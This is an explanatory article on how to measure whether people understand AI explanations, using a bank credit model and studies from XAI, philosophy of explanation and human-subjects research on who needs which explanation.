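# Measuring whether people understand AI explanations, when different people need different ones

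## What is being measured when an AI explanation is evaluated?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. An explanation is information for a person about why a system produced a certain output or how the system works in general. A user is anyone who receives an explanation, including someone who never operates the system but is affected by its decision. Evaluating an explanation means finding out whether it served its purpose. This is difficult because "understandable" covers several purposes, and none of them has an agreed unit of measurement. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that the field had no standard way to define or evaluate explainability.

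People wanted explanations from AI long before they tried to measure them. In the 1970s, expert systems ran on hand-written rules, and MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that such lists did not give users what they needed to understand a system. Machine learning then replaced the hand-written rules with patterns that a program extracts from data, and the methods that performed best tended to be the hardest to explain. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme on the problem, with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha held that an automatic score, though convenient, was not enough. The teams had to run experiments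 on people and measure their satisfaction, their mental model (a person's own picture of how the system works), their performance on a task and their trust. According to DARPA's Turek in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, the programme's studies eventually included 12,700 participants.

### A credit model and its four users

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learned model to score loan applications. The model takes in facts about the applicant, called features, such as income, debts and the share of past payments made on time. It outputs a score, and the bank lends if the score is 50 or above. One applicant scores 31, so the bank refuses the loan.

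Four people now have a use for an explanation. The applicant wants to know why the loan was refused and what to change before reapplying. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the score. The developer is looking for places where the model goes wrong. The auditor wants to know whether the model as a whole complies with the law, and may have little interest in this particular refusal. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) considered a very similar group in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, and attributed the lack of a precise definition of "explanation" to this variety of people and settings. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, would replace the question of whether a system is interpretable with the question of to whom it is interpretable.

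These users can choose from several kinds of explanation. A feature attribution divides the responsibility for one score among the features, for example minus 12 for late payments and plus 4 for income. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature a value for one prediction by averaging how much that feature shifts the output across the possible combinations of features.

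A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. For example, with two fewer open loans, the score would have been 50. An explanation by similar examples shows past customers who resemble the applicant and how they repaid. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an IBM demonstration in which the loan officer sees similar customers, the bank customer gets an explanation close to a counterfactual, and the data scientist gets a model simple enough to read.

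That last option removes the need to explain a complicated model after the fact, because the bank could use a short list of rules instead. *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023) presents such a credit model. One of the rules it learned counted against applicants whose information had been verified. A developer who reads that rule has good reason to check the training data, but an applicant could do very little with it.

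Language models have made free text another form of explanation. Paterakis and colleagues propose using them to turn technical output into an account suited to each reader. But fluent text may have no connection to what the credit model computed. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) therefore used a language model to interpret the user's question and word the reply, but computed the figures with ordinary explanation methods.

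Their work began with interviews about a credit model, which showed that what users can learn depends heavily on the kind of explanation they have. Nine people with no training in machine learning looked at explanations, each for an applicant with a score of 31. For each one, they answered which three features had the biggest impact, whether a given feature helped or hurt, whether raising it would raise the score, and what the applicant could change to reach 50. A SHAP attribution answers the first two questions, while a counterfactual answers only the last. The participants generally read correctly what an explanation showed, but they rarely noticed when it lacked the information they were looking for. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. They may not be, because a small change in one feature may be enough to raise the score even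 when a different feature did most to lower it.

### Constructs, metrics, proxies and validity

When the loan officer claims to understand the model, nobody can observe that understanding directly. Social scientists have long worked with such qualities, and in *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) set out to bring vocabulary from the social sciences into computer science. A construct is a quality one wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or, here, understanding. A metric is a procedure that produces a number meant to represent the construct, such as a ten-question quiz about the credit model. A proxy is something easier to measure that is used in place of what one cares about.

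Proxies can cause harm. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of American healthcare models that were meant to find the patients with the greatest care needs but predicted the cost of care instead. The arithmetic was fine, but cost was the wrong proxy for need because it depends on access to care as well as on illness. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs, and in one model only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black.

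Validity is the degree to which a metric measures the construct its users claim it measures. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises the standard view that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of the scores, not to the test itself. The same quiz might be decent evidence that an applicant knows what to change but no evidence that an auditor could spot discrimination. A test can fall short by leaving out part of the construct or by measuring something else as well, as when a quiz about the credit model mostly measures skill at reading charts. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is always a matter of degree, and they divide it into seven aspects. Three of these matter most for judging explanations.

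A test has content validity if its items cover the whole construct, not just the part that is easy to test. After their interviews, Xuan and colleagues ran an online experiment with 316 participants that shows how much coverage can affect results. Each participant answered ten questions about an explanation of the credit model. The explanation contained the answers to four of them, and the correct reply to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw a feature attribution with no further help got 67.6% right on the four answerable questions and 49.3% right overall, which implies about 37% on the other six. With only the answerable questions, these users would have seemed fairly competent.

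Convergent validity means that measures of the same thing agree. If a clarity rating and a prediction test both measure understanding, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the other. Agreement is weak evidence, though, when the measures share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a tool for predicting reoffending would probably correlate with other tools that also count arrests in place of crimes, and that the correlation would hide the problem. Discriminant validity is the converse requirement that measures of different things be distinguishable. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for spotting fake reviews, reports on six questionnaire scales for explanation quality, including satisfaction, cognitive load and decision support. Each scale was internally consistent, with reliability coefficients between .71 and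 .88, but the scales overlapped so heavily that many pairs failed the usual statistical test for being distinct. Respondents may have based their answers on all six scales on one general impression of the explanation.

Predictive validity concerns whether a score predicts something that matters and that the metric did not already include. For the loan officer, that might be the number of mistaken refusals caught in the following month. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lays out the chain of such predictions that the DARPA programme worked from: good explanations satisfy users and improve their mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. The chain is a hypothesis, and every link needs its own evidence. It seems unsafe to infer better performance from users' preferences alone. According to Turek, users in the programme's studies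 preferred systems that explained their decisions, but the explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for the help to matter.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by how much of the real situation they keep.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task or a shortened version of it. At the bank, loan officers would decide applications with and without explanations, and researchers would count the errors the officers caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help others with the same task. This kind of evaluation is more expensive than the others because it takes up experts' working hours and needs careful design. In lending, it can also be slow, since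 a loan can take years to go bad. But it requires the fewest assumptions, because it directly tests whether the explanation serves its purpose. Applying the result to another bank, or to applicants instead of officers, requires further assumptions.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people but gives them a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (a test of what is called simulatability), or work out what would have to change for the output to be different. Participants can be lay people, which makes this kind of evaluation far cheaper. Xuan and colleagues paid 320 people $6.10 each for an online experiment that took about 15 minutes. To make the situation familiar, they recast data about credit lines secured on a home as requests for a higher credit card limit. This approach assumes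 that the simplified task preserves the essence of the real one. That may well be true for reading a chart, but it is less obvious for the pressures of an actual refusal, since the participants were not waiting for real credit.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people at all. A researcher picks a formal property, such as the number of rules in a model or the depth of a decision tree, and computes it. LIME has a proxy of this kind built into its definition. For a model f and a case x, it picks the simple model g that minimises

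L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates f on cases near x, with πₓ setting what counts as near, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The term L is about faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Ω stands in for the reader. In their experiments Ribeiro and colleagues set it as a cap on the number of features in the explanation, the same cap for everybody, although they remark that it could vary with what the user can handle. They are also careful to call Ω a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability". Computing it costs next to nothing, and the number can be useful, provided that somebody has already shown with human participants that shorter explanations of this type are easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim make that prior work a condition of using the method, with some allowance for immature techniques and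 for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

Researchers have mostly not tested their AI explanation methods with people. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found 126, or 0.7%, that had done so. Many of the 18,254 papers never explicitly claimed that humans could understand the result, but even among those that did, only about half had tested the claim.

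### What no level of evaluation observes

Even in the most realistic of these experiments, researchers have to infer understanding from a rating, a prediction or a decision. People can also sincerely believe they understand something when they don't. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), which looks back on their part in the DARPA programme, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues report that people "conjure fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and that these are often hard to break. Someone with a wrong model of the bank's scoring may feel well informed and still guess the easy cases correctly, so ratings and short quizzes can both overstate understanding.

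Users also differ in how much they need to understand, and sometimes they need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of sorting mail by postal code, on the grounds that errors do little harm or that long use has led us to trust the system. Hoffman and colleagues argue that explanation is an interaction rather than a property of statements, and that it depends on what the user needs, already knows and is trying to do. A loan officer with a queue of applications has minutes to spend on an explanation, while an auditor looking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand, so the lender may not want every user to understand more. Most applicants would fail a quiz hard enough to qualify an auditor, including those who know which debt to pay off before they apply again.

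## What does it mean to understand an AI system?

A loan applicant who knows which debt to pay off understands something about the bank's credit model. So does an auditor who can show that the model treats two groups differently, but the auditor's understanding may differ in kind, not just in amount. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Rohlfing, Scharlau and colleagues, 2023) names better understanding as the goal of giving or seeking explanations. Philosophers have argued for decades about what an explanation is and what it takes to understand something, and their answers lead to different tests of understanding.

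### What a why-question asks for

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argued that the wording alone does not settle what the question is. Three things do. The topic, P, is the fact that the asker wants a reason for. The contrast class, X, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation, R, fixes what sort of reason would count. A why-question Q is then the triple

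Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

To illustrate R, van Fraassen imagines a father asking his teenage son why the porch light is on. "Because the switch is closed" is an impudent reply if the father wants to know whether they are expecting company, but a sensible one if the two are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit.

An applicant who asks "Why did the bank refuse this loan?" means "rather than grant it", so the contrast class contains two outcomes for one person. An auditor may ask the same question while thinking of a similar applicant who got the loan. The auditor's contrast class is "the bank refused this applicant" and "the bank refused that one". Three late payments may be a good answer for the applicant, but if the other applicant also paid late three times, they don't answer the auditor's question, because they do not favour one alternative over the other. Van Fraassen requires the topic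 to be the only true member of its contrast class, so if the bank refused both people, the auditor's question does not arise and the right response is to correct the auditor.

Van Fraassen judges an answer by how probable it is, how far it shifts probability towards the topic and away from the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. Since the shift is relative to the alternatives, a good answer can make the topic less probable. In one numerical example, the topic and nine rivals each start with a probability of 0.099. Given the answer, the topic's probability falls to 0.090 and each rival's to about 0.001, so the topic is now roughly a hundred times as probable as any rival. Van Fraassen admits being less confident in this part of the theory than in the analysis of questions. An answer scores highest if, together with the background theory, it implies the topic and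 rules out the alternatives. By that measure alone, a printout of the model's whole calculation would be ideal for every user, so it must be R that makes it a bad answer for the applicant.

Van Fraassen argues that the answers for different users cannot be combined into a single complete explanation, using an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. A physician attributes a death on the road to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to faulty brakes and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner holds the vehicle fixed and imagines a different road, while the carriage-builder holds the road fixed and imagines better brakes, and nobody can do both at once. The same problem arises at the bank, where the applicant takes the model as given and asks about different finances, while the developer takes the applicant's data as given and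 asks about a different model.

### Can anything explain anything?

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, objected that van Fraassen had put no limit on the relevance relation, R. They argued that without a limit, for any two true statements, there is a context in which one is the only explanation of the other. In their example, the question is why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the planets then counts as a relevant answer. By the same reasoning, an applicant's star sign could explain why they were refused a loan.

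Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen did set a limit. Accepted science determines which factors could matter, and the asker's interests only narrow those down. Van Fraassen would therefore reject the question about Kennedy and the planets. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, likewise concludes that the objection misunderstands the role of context. Van Fraassen's book partly supports each side. It states the limit plainly, but its formal theory lets even "spells cast by witches" count as relevant to why an electrical conductor warped, and excludes them only in the later evaluation.

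Kitcher and Salmon also thought that adding a limit would conflict with van Fraassen's empiricism, because a theory would then need some objective virtue beyond fitting what people observe. Lloyd and Anderson answer that people can find out which relations are objective only by consulting the theories they currently accept.

Much of this dispute doesn't arise with a credit model, because the bank can change one input, run the model again and see whether the score changes. If the model never receives the applicant's date of birth, or anything that stands in for it, then the applicant's star sign can't be a reason for the score, even if the user is interested in astrology. The user's purpose determines which question to answer, but facts about the model limit which answers are correct. Many answers will still be correct, and most of them will be useless to any particular user.

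### How people explain things to each other

Van Fraassen argued mostly from examples, whereas Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed social science findings on explanation, which he thought most AI researchers were unaware of. People ask for explanations with a contrasting case in mind, which Miller calls a foil. They hardly ever expect the complete cause of an event, and they select from the causes in a biased way. Explanation is also social, because explainers fit it to what the other person seems to believe. Statistical generalisations do not satisfy people unless the generalisations are themselves explained causally.

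A contrast can make the explainer's job easier. Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable AI*, cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that one need only understand the difference between two cases, not every cause of either. To answer the auditor, the bank can start with the features on which the two applicants differ. There is some disagreement about how much the idea adds. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the philosopher Ruben's view that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts well, but still recommends contrastive explanations for AI because they concern a single case and are simpler to produce than explanations of the whole model.

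Researchers often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. A contrastive explanation is about what happened, such as "The bank refused the loan because you have five open loans, where successful applicants have three", while a counterfactual one is about what would have happened, such as "With two fewer open loans, you would have scored 50." *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that the difference is less clear when there are only two possible outcomes, as in this loan decision. It proposes building the foil, the alternative that the explanation contrasts with the AI's decision, from the reasoning of the person who receives the explanation. A loan officer who would have approved the application because of the applicant's high income then learns why income did not outweigh the debts, and a colleague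 with a different misconception would need a different explanation.

Miller's review is good evidence about what explanations people ask for and accept from one another, but weaker evidence about what makes them understand a model. A short, selective explanation may please the applicant but omit what an auditor needed to see. The demand for causes is also hard to satisfy. The credit model has learned that people with late payments default more often, but an accurate account of its score does not explain why those people default more. *Explainable AI in healthcare* describes the same problem in medicine, where many of the people involved want causal explanations that XAI methods often cannot provide.

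Researchers are paying new attention to the social side of explanation now that people put their questions to chatbots. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) criticize researchers for studying explanations as fixed objects when people experience them as conversations. They argue that timing, tone and the history of the conversation help determine whether an explanation works. So far they support this only with three illustrative scenarios, but if they are right, a test of one isolated explanation would miss part of what it is meant to evaluate.

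### Understanding as a set of abilities

Researchers who know what people ask for still need a way to tell whether they understood the answer. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose describing understanding by what a person can do. Philosophers, psychologists and education researchers had already used abilities such as putting an explanation into one's own words and answering what-if questions, and Speith and colleagues sort these abilities into six groups. Their running example is a hiring system, but the groups apply easily to the bank.

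| Ability | At the bank | How researchers have tested it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising what an output means | The applicant sees that 31 is below the threshold of 50 | Most studies take this ability for granted |
| Assessing whether an output or a system is adequate | The loan officer spots a score that rests on an outdated income figure | Participants choose between equally accurate models that work in different ways |
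| Predicting what the system will do | The officer estimates the next applicant's score | Participants work out the model's output for new cases |
| Intervening to get a result | The applicant picks a debt to pay off, or the developer changes the model | Participants name the values that must change to reverse an output, or improve a model |
| Explaining the system or its output | The officer tells the applicant what led to the refusal | Participants find the source of a model's failure |
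| Designing a system | The developer specifies a model that meets set standards of accuracy and fairness | Speith and colleagues knew of no experiments |

The abilities run roughly from easy to hard, with exceptions. For example, someone might be able to explain how a score came about but know too little about lending to judge whether it was reasonable. Speith and colleagues do not want every explanation to be designed for the most demanding ability. In their example, a rejected job applicant called April wants to know whether the decision was fair. She has to assess what led to that one output, in particular whether a protected attribute such as sex played a part. An auditor called Sam has to assess statistics across many decisions and also predict whether the system will stay within the chosen standard of fairness.

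People can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. If a bank refuses 80% of applications, a participant who always predicts "refuse" will be right 80% of the time. Another participant may repeat an explanation word for word without understanding it. Speith and colleagues don't count lucky guesses as predicting or parroting as explaining, and they suggest asking participants to reformulate the explanation or make predictions across a range of altered cases. They would also exclude people's ratings of their own understanding, citing studies such as Rozenblit and Keil (2002), which found that people systematically overestimate how well they understand everyday objects.

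The opposite error is also possible, because a person may understand a system but be unable to put it into words. The philosopher Krishnan (2020) thinks practical abilities are more likely to result from a system's interpretability than to constitute it. Speith and colleagues concede that their tests would be fallible proxies under a demanding philosophical account of understanding. INF Wiki's *Understanding*, a page from Bielefeld University, distinguishes enabling, which equips someone to choose or perform an action, from comprehension, a reflective awareness that can grow into a conceptual framework. This distinction suggests that the tests might miss comprehension.

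Two loan officers could have identical scores on every test in the table, even though one has memorised rules of thumb and the other has grasped how the features work together. The difference could show when the bank retrains the model, or when a customer asks something the tests didn't cover. A defender of the abilities view can answer that this is a difference in ability, and that the researchers should have tested more varied cases. That seems largely right, but nobody can test every case, so two people with the same score may still have learned different things. The bank would have little reason to care about a difference that never affected anything either officer did.

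Krishnan would go further and stop trying to define understanding, so that researchers could work directly on goals such as fairness. Speith and colleagues object that people often need to know whether a system is fair, which is different from the system being fair.

### Does an explanation have to be true?

*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) also starts from understanding instead of explanation, but for a different reason. Philosophers of science traditionally require an explanation to be true. Páez believes nobody can meet this requirement for an opaque model, such as a deep neural network, because its decisions can't be traced to particular causal paths inside it. Understanding may not require everything to be true. An underground map helps travellers understand the network better by distorting the distances and the positions of the tunnels,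 as long as the lines, stations and intersections are right. Páez thinks a simple model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the complicated one can help in the same way.

Such a stand-in has to fit the original closely enough, come with information about where it fails, and be comprehensible to its intended user. Comprehensibility depends on background knowledge, expertise and the time available, and Páez complains that the field had entirely neglected time. The experimental evidence was thin. Páez cites a study by Huysmans and colleagues (2011) in which people solved credit-scoring problems with different kinds of simple model. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with decision trees or rules. But the formats were extremely simple and all 51 participants were graduate business students, so the result may not hold for credit applicants.

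Páez's case against true explanations looks overstated for the bank's model. Training may involve chance, but a finished credit model will normally give the same score for the same data. The claim that two fewer open loans would have raised the score to 50 is therefore either true or false, and the bank can check it. Páez would reply that this claim is a hypothetical statement, not an explanation, and that it brings little understanding. Someone who only changes inputs and watches the output can form generalisations, but on very little evidence. Real what-if reasoning requires knowing how the model works, so understanding one decision takes some understanding of the whole model. By this standard, the applicant who knows which debt to pay off does not yet understand the refusal.

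### Whose purpose counts?

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, would be more lenient with that applicant if the purpose is to reapply successfully. They define a system or prediction as explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can convey information that lets the audience draw the inferences needed for a given purpose. A system is therefore explainable only relative to an audience and a purpose.

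The purpose comes from the conversation in which somebody claims that a system is or isn't explainable, so it may differ from the audience's own. If a regulator decides that applicants must be able to contest a refusal, the bank has to enable them to do so, even if most of them only want to know when to apply again. Nyrup and Robinson's definition doesn't settle which purpose should take priority, which they see as a question of values that people ought to argue about openly.

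Nyrup and Robinson apply the definition to a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. It was 88% accurate on data from outside the original study. The model is a simple weighted sum of nine features, some clinical and some from brain scans, and its developers called it interpretable. Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is interpretable for further research, because neuroscientists can easily compare the features with earlier findings. A physician who must decide whether to introduce the model at a hospital with different patients has a harder task, because depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty can all affect the brain activity that the model uses, and nobody knows whether they would make its predictions less accurate. A physician treating one patient must decide how to weigh the prediction against, say,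 a blood test that may partly reflect the same brain activity.

The model has the same nine features in all three situations, so a simplicity score, like the complexity term in LIME, would be identical each time, although Nyrup and Robinson reach different verdicts. The physicians mainly lack knowledge about the brain, which no explanation of the model's arithmetic could give them. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) treat explanation as an interaction, as Hoffman and colleagues do, and say that the participants' tools, as well as their goals, affect its quality.

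### Could there be one standard for everyone?

Kitcher and Salmon's worry applies to this definition too, and Nyrup and Robinson accept part of it. Suppose a coma patient's relatives believe in astrology, and the only purpose of an explanation is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. Astrological information would then be a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson think this is tolerable because truth or accuracy is nearly always one of the purposes, and because anyone who wanted to leave it out would have to defend that choice on ethical grounds. Even so, a bank that cared only about giving refused applicants a plausible story could meet the definition without telling them anything true about its model, and any objection would have to be an ethical one.

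Salmon wanted relevance to be objective, and he drew on the work of the philosopher Peter Railton to make it so. Lloyd and Anderson describe Railton's ideal explanatory text, which would contain everything objectively relevant to an event, no matter who is asking. A statement is explanatory to the degree that it reduces uncertainty about what the text contains. For the refused loan, the text might be the full record of how the bank trained the model and how the model arrived at 31. A researcher could then score any explanation by how much of that record it conveys, without reference to the reader.

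Lloyd and Anderson argue that an ideal text would make no difference to how scientists give and judge explanations, since they can consult only the theories they have. That argument is less persuasive for software, because the bank can keep most of the record and compare explanations with it. A user-independent standard of correctness is therefore more realistic for a credit model than for the extinction of a species. Usefulness still depends on the user. Salmon himself accepted that context determines which part of the text is salient, and van Fraassen had argued that even an omniscient being's information would not in itself be an explanation. An applicant could read the complete record, which would get the best possible score on Railton's measure, without finding out which debt to pay off.

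## Who needs an explanation, and in what situations?

A user has an explanation need when they understand less than they must for a given purpose and situation. An applicant who gets the loan usually has no such need, even if they know nothing about the model. Researchers cannot observe the need directly, so they look for signs that people want an explanation or benefit from one. People show that they want an explanation by asking for it, opening it or calling it important. They benefit if they do something better with it than they would have without it. Either can happen without the other. A refused applicant may want an explanation and learn nothing useful from it, while a loan officer who trusts a wrong score could benefit from an explanation but see no reason to ask.

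### How often people ask

*Explanations from Intelligent Systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999) reviewed research on expert systems and similar software. It concluded that explanations matter to users who notice an anomaly, want to learn, or lack a particular piece of knowledge they need for the problem at hand. At the bank, an officer who expected a score of about 60 and sees 31 has noticed an anomaly, and a new officer may want to learn. Even these users will ignore an explanation that takes too much effort to get, so the paper recommended making explanations specific to the case and displaying them automatically where this would not get in the way.

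In *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*, Lim and Dey (2009) studied what people want to know about software that senses its surroundings and acts without waiting for an instruction. They wrote scenarios about four such applications. In one experiment they collected people's questions about each scenario, and in another they asked which kinds of information people would want and whether getting it satisfied them. People wanted to know different things in different circumstances, so an application that answered every possible question would tell them much that they didn't care about. Both experiments used imagined situations and measured what people wanted to know.

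*Are Explanations Always Important?* (Bunt, Lount and Lauzon, 2012) studied everyday use of systems whose mistakes do users little harm, such as recommenders. In interviews, 21 people generally thought that looking at an explanation wouldn't be worth the effort, and some systems made sense to them without one. In a two-week diary study that followed, 14 people wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

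Surveys often give a very different impression. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (Alamoudi, 2026) asked 60 people about a proposed system that would analyse patients' reviews of healthcare providers. About 84% said it was important to understand why the system had classified a review as it did, although a misclassified review would rarely do much harm. People may care more about healthcare than about recommendations, but how the question was asked probably matters too. It is easy to agree in a survey that explanations are important, whereas the diarists were thinking about whether they wanted one at a particular moment. A bank that relied on surveys would probably overestimate how many applicants would read its explanations. The diary method can underestimate the need for explanations, because people who don't know that a system has made a mistake won't record a wish to have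 it explained.

### Differences between roles

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on a system's output within their existing routines, while the AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these views are, but they suggest that developers may explain a system badly because they explain what they would want to know themselves. The bank's developer, for example, might give the loan officer an accuracy figure when the officer needs to know whether to phone the applicant about a missing payslip.

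The people affected by an output may want something different again. In November 2026, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* reported how physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than physicians were. Perhaps patients, like loan applicants, more often want to know what they could change. But this result concerns satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a counterfactual even if they misread it, as most of Xuan and colleagues' interviewees did.

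Some patients do not want to hear about the AI. In the interviews and focus groups for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared the physician to a plumber, whose customers have no interest in the choice of tools. Another wanted to know when AI had influenced the physician's opinion. Both had the same role but wanted different information. The difference seemed to depend on how much patients trusted their physician and how much control they wanted.

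*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of written explanation among lay people who imagined being subject to an automated decision, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis, a self-driving car's action or a film recommendation. One explanation listed all the causes. Three named only what distinguished the person from someone with the opposite outcome, from their own past self, or from a hypothetical self who would have got a different result. The last two described people with the same outcome, one briefly and the other in full.

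The short contrasts were not the most preferred or the most understandable in general, although Miller's review had suggested that people ask for selective, contrastive explanations. People's ratings varied with the context, their own traits and the mental effort involved. Ahn and colleagues give a plausible reason, which is that a short explanation may not address what the person already suspects. If a retired applicant thinks that the bank refused the loan because of age, an explanation that mentions only open debts may seem evasive. A complete list settles whether age played a part, but the applicant has to read all of it. The study measured how people rated the explanations, so it cannot show which one would have helped an applicant get the next loan.

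### What the user already knows

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, used two prediction tasks to test whether people's knowledge of a subject changes how explanations affect them. In one, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. In the other, they predicted what kind of forest covered a piece of land, a subject they thought they knew much less about. An AI model gave them advice with one of four common kinds of explanation, or with none. Wang and Yin tested whether each kind improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognise when it was uncertain, and led them to trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong.

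On the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of these aims. On the reoffending task, showing how much each feature contributed achieved more of them than the other kinds of explanation, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve trust in the desired way. This is probably because people compare an explanation with what they already know. Someone who knows nothing about forests cannot tell whether the model should rely so heavily on elevation. But Wang and Yin compared two tasks rather than experts and novices on the same task, so some other difference between the tasks may have contributed.

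*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. When the AI was right, explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13%, but the effect was much weaker among people with clinical training. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the physicians were not significantly more accurate with an explanation than with a plain prediction, although their confidence better matched whether they were right.

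A German team found a similar pattern with chest X-rays. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that explained AI advice significantly improved diagnoses by internal medicine and emergency physicians, but only slightly improved those by radiologists.

These studies measured benefit, but accuracy can rise either because people understand the explanations or because they defer to the advice. Novices start with more errors, so they gain a lot by following correct advice, whether or not they understand the reasons for it. The skin study could separate deference from understanding because it also included wrong diagnoses, and explanations of those could mislead lay people. Wang and Yin's participants faced a harder test because they had to tell good advice from bad. The medical results are therefore compatible with theirs. People with little knowledge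 of a subject may follow an explained answer more readily while being less able to judge the explanation.

Experts can benefit too, if the explanation gives them something to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments of patient cases with help from a language model. Some saw only the model's diagnosis, some saw a list of alternative diagnoses, and some saw step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues report that accuracy with the step-by-step reasoning was 7.2% higher than with the diagnosis alone and 9.7% higher than with the list. By those figures, the list did no better than no explanation. The radiologists had the same specialist training in each case, so whether they benefited depended on the form of the explanation.

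Knowing about AI is different from knowing about medicine or lending. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues compared how people with and without a background in AI perceived several kinds of explanation. Both groups put unwarranted faith in numbers, though for different reasons, and both found uses for explanations that the designers had not intended. The study examined perceptions, but it gives a bank little reason to assume that its developers will read a table of SHAP values more sceptically than its loan applicants will.

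People may also know a particular program well. In *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail*, Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues (2025) tested whether experienced users want less detail in explanations. The 58 adults in the study took a quiz on web browsers and office software. They then saw example explanations at five levels of detail, from a single plain sentence about inserting an image to an account of colour saturation and custom scripts, and said which level they preferred.

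Participants' knowledge was almost unrelated to the level of explanation they preferred. The correlation was −0.07 for office software and −0.03 for browsers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The middle level was the most popular for both. Knowledge was related to the preferred form of explanation only for office software, where people who knew more tended to choose simpler forms, such as a short text instead of a video (−0.49). Seven people ticked "none" as a preferred form for browsers and four did so for office software, but three of these people also ticked another form, perhaps because they wanted explanations only some of the time.

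Nobody in that study had to use an explanation to get something done, so the results don't show whether explanations help people. The questions were also about buttons and menus, not AI. An officer who knows the bank's software well may still not know why the model scored an applicant at 31.

### Stakes, surprise and time

The same person needs more explanation for some decisions than for others. In the interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, six clinicians said the need depends on how complex the patient's condition and the decision are. A nurse contrasted a recommendation about which bed to put a patient in with a diagnosis of pneumonia that might be confused with chronic lung disease. Only two clinicians mentioned staff experience, and one of them thought junior colleagues needed explanations more than senior ones.

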